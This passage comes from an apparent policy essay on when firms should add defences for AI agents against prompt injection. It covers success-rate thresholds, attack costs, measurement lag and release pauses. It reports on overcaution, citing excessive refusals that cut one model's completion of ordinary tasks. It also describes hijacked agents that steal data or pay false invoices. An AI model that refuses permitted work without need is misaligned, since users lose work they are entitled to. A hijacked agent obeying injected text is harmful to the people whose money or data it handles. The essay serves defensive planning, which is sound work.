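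The thresholds are judgements, and a firm that knows its own costs (C) and losses (L) should use C/L instead. A misled user can often check an answer, so the threshold for read-only agents is high, and the defence is cheap. Stolen data can't be taken back, so the threshold for data-sending agents is much lower. The 10% completion rate is about the lowest that a tester can rule out with 30 hijacked runs. The status of data-sending agents is listed as only "probably" because *BrowseSafe++* combined theft with other goals that change something. On the combined measure, the best agent scored 7.9% and the worst 91.4%.

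The basic defences for agents that spend money have no threshold because attacks already cost so little. At $23 or even $264 per successful attack, an attacker could profit from stealing nearly any payment worth automating. The strict level covers attacks that ordinary permissions can't stop, such as a false invoice that matches a real order.

The firm should also have a rule for relaxing a defence that a threshold has triggered. It could do so when two successive models score below half the threshold against current attackers. Without such a rule, each time a model crosses the threshold, the firm adds a permanent restriction, and staff have good reason to resist the next one.

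### Whether to wait for a threshold

Critics of waiting can point out that, for short attacks, agents have already passed most of the thresholds a cautious firm might have set in 2025 (see the table's last column). A firm that begins measuring now would mainly learn that it should already have strengthened its defences.

Measurements also lag behind the models, because tests take time to design and customers may have replaced a model by the time its results are ready. If another model jumped ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview did, a firm that relied on the trend would have about seven months less than it expected. Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out its own threshold suggests that even a developer with full access to a model can't always tell when the model has crossed a threshold.

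Adding defences to an agent already in use is also slow. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting, even though most such flaws have a patch. A firm that has built its business around an agent with unrestricted access would have to redesign the agent's permissions and retrain its staff.

Developers can give their customers more time to prepare by pausing the release of more advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in late November Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up. While the pause lasts, new releases won't make agents built on Claude better at completing attacks. But injections can still improve during one developer's pause, because attackers can write them with other companies' models.

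Those who favour waiting reply that strict defences make agents less useful. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 42 of 60 ordinary tasks in the AgentDyn test, compared with 50 for GPT-5.5, and that excessive refusals explained much of its lower score. But in a much larger set of attacks, 2.2% succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 20.8% against GPT-5.5.

The loss of usefulness affects every task, while the protection matters only when there is an attack. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an injection as good as those in the larger set. Choosing Opus 5 over GPT-5.5 would then prevent about one successful attack in every 5,400 tasks, at the cost of roughly 700 unfinished ones. That would be a bad bargain for an agent that summarises news, but a good one for an agent that could empty a bank account. (The comparison is rough, because eight tasks out of 60 is a small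 difference and refusals don't explain all of it.)

A defence that blocks 700 jobs for every attack it stops also gives staff a strong reason to switch it off. If a firm imposes such a defence in a year without attacks, staff may have switched it off by the time attacks arrive. There is less evidence for this than for the loss of usefulness, but it fits with how users start approving requests without reading them when most are harmless.

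SecPO training, by contrast, left Qwen3.6-27B's score on the same 60 tasks unchanged at 43. A firm has little reason to delay a defence that affects performance so little, whatever the indicators show. Waiting makes sense only when the defence would block a lot of legitimate work and the firm could undo the agent's mistakes.

Even then, the firm can build the defence now and switch it on later. Most of the nine months in the earlier example would go on designing and testing, which don't restrict anyone's work. Once the defence is ready, D falls to perhaps a week, and the agent can stay unrestricted until the early quantile is about that far away. The firm would have to keep the unused defence working through every software change. It would also have to make the defence switch on automatically when a new model crosses the threshold, because a model can have the missing skill on the day it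 is released.
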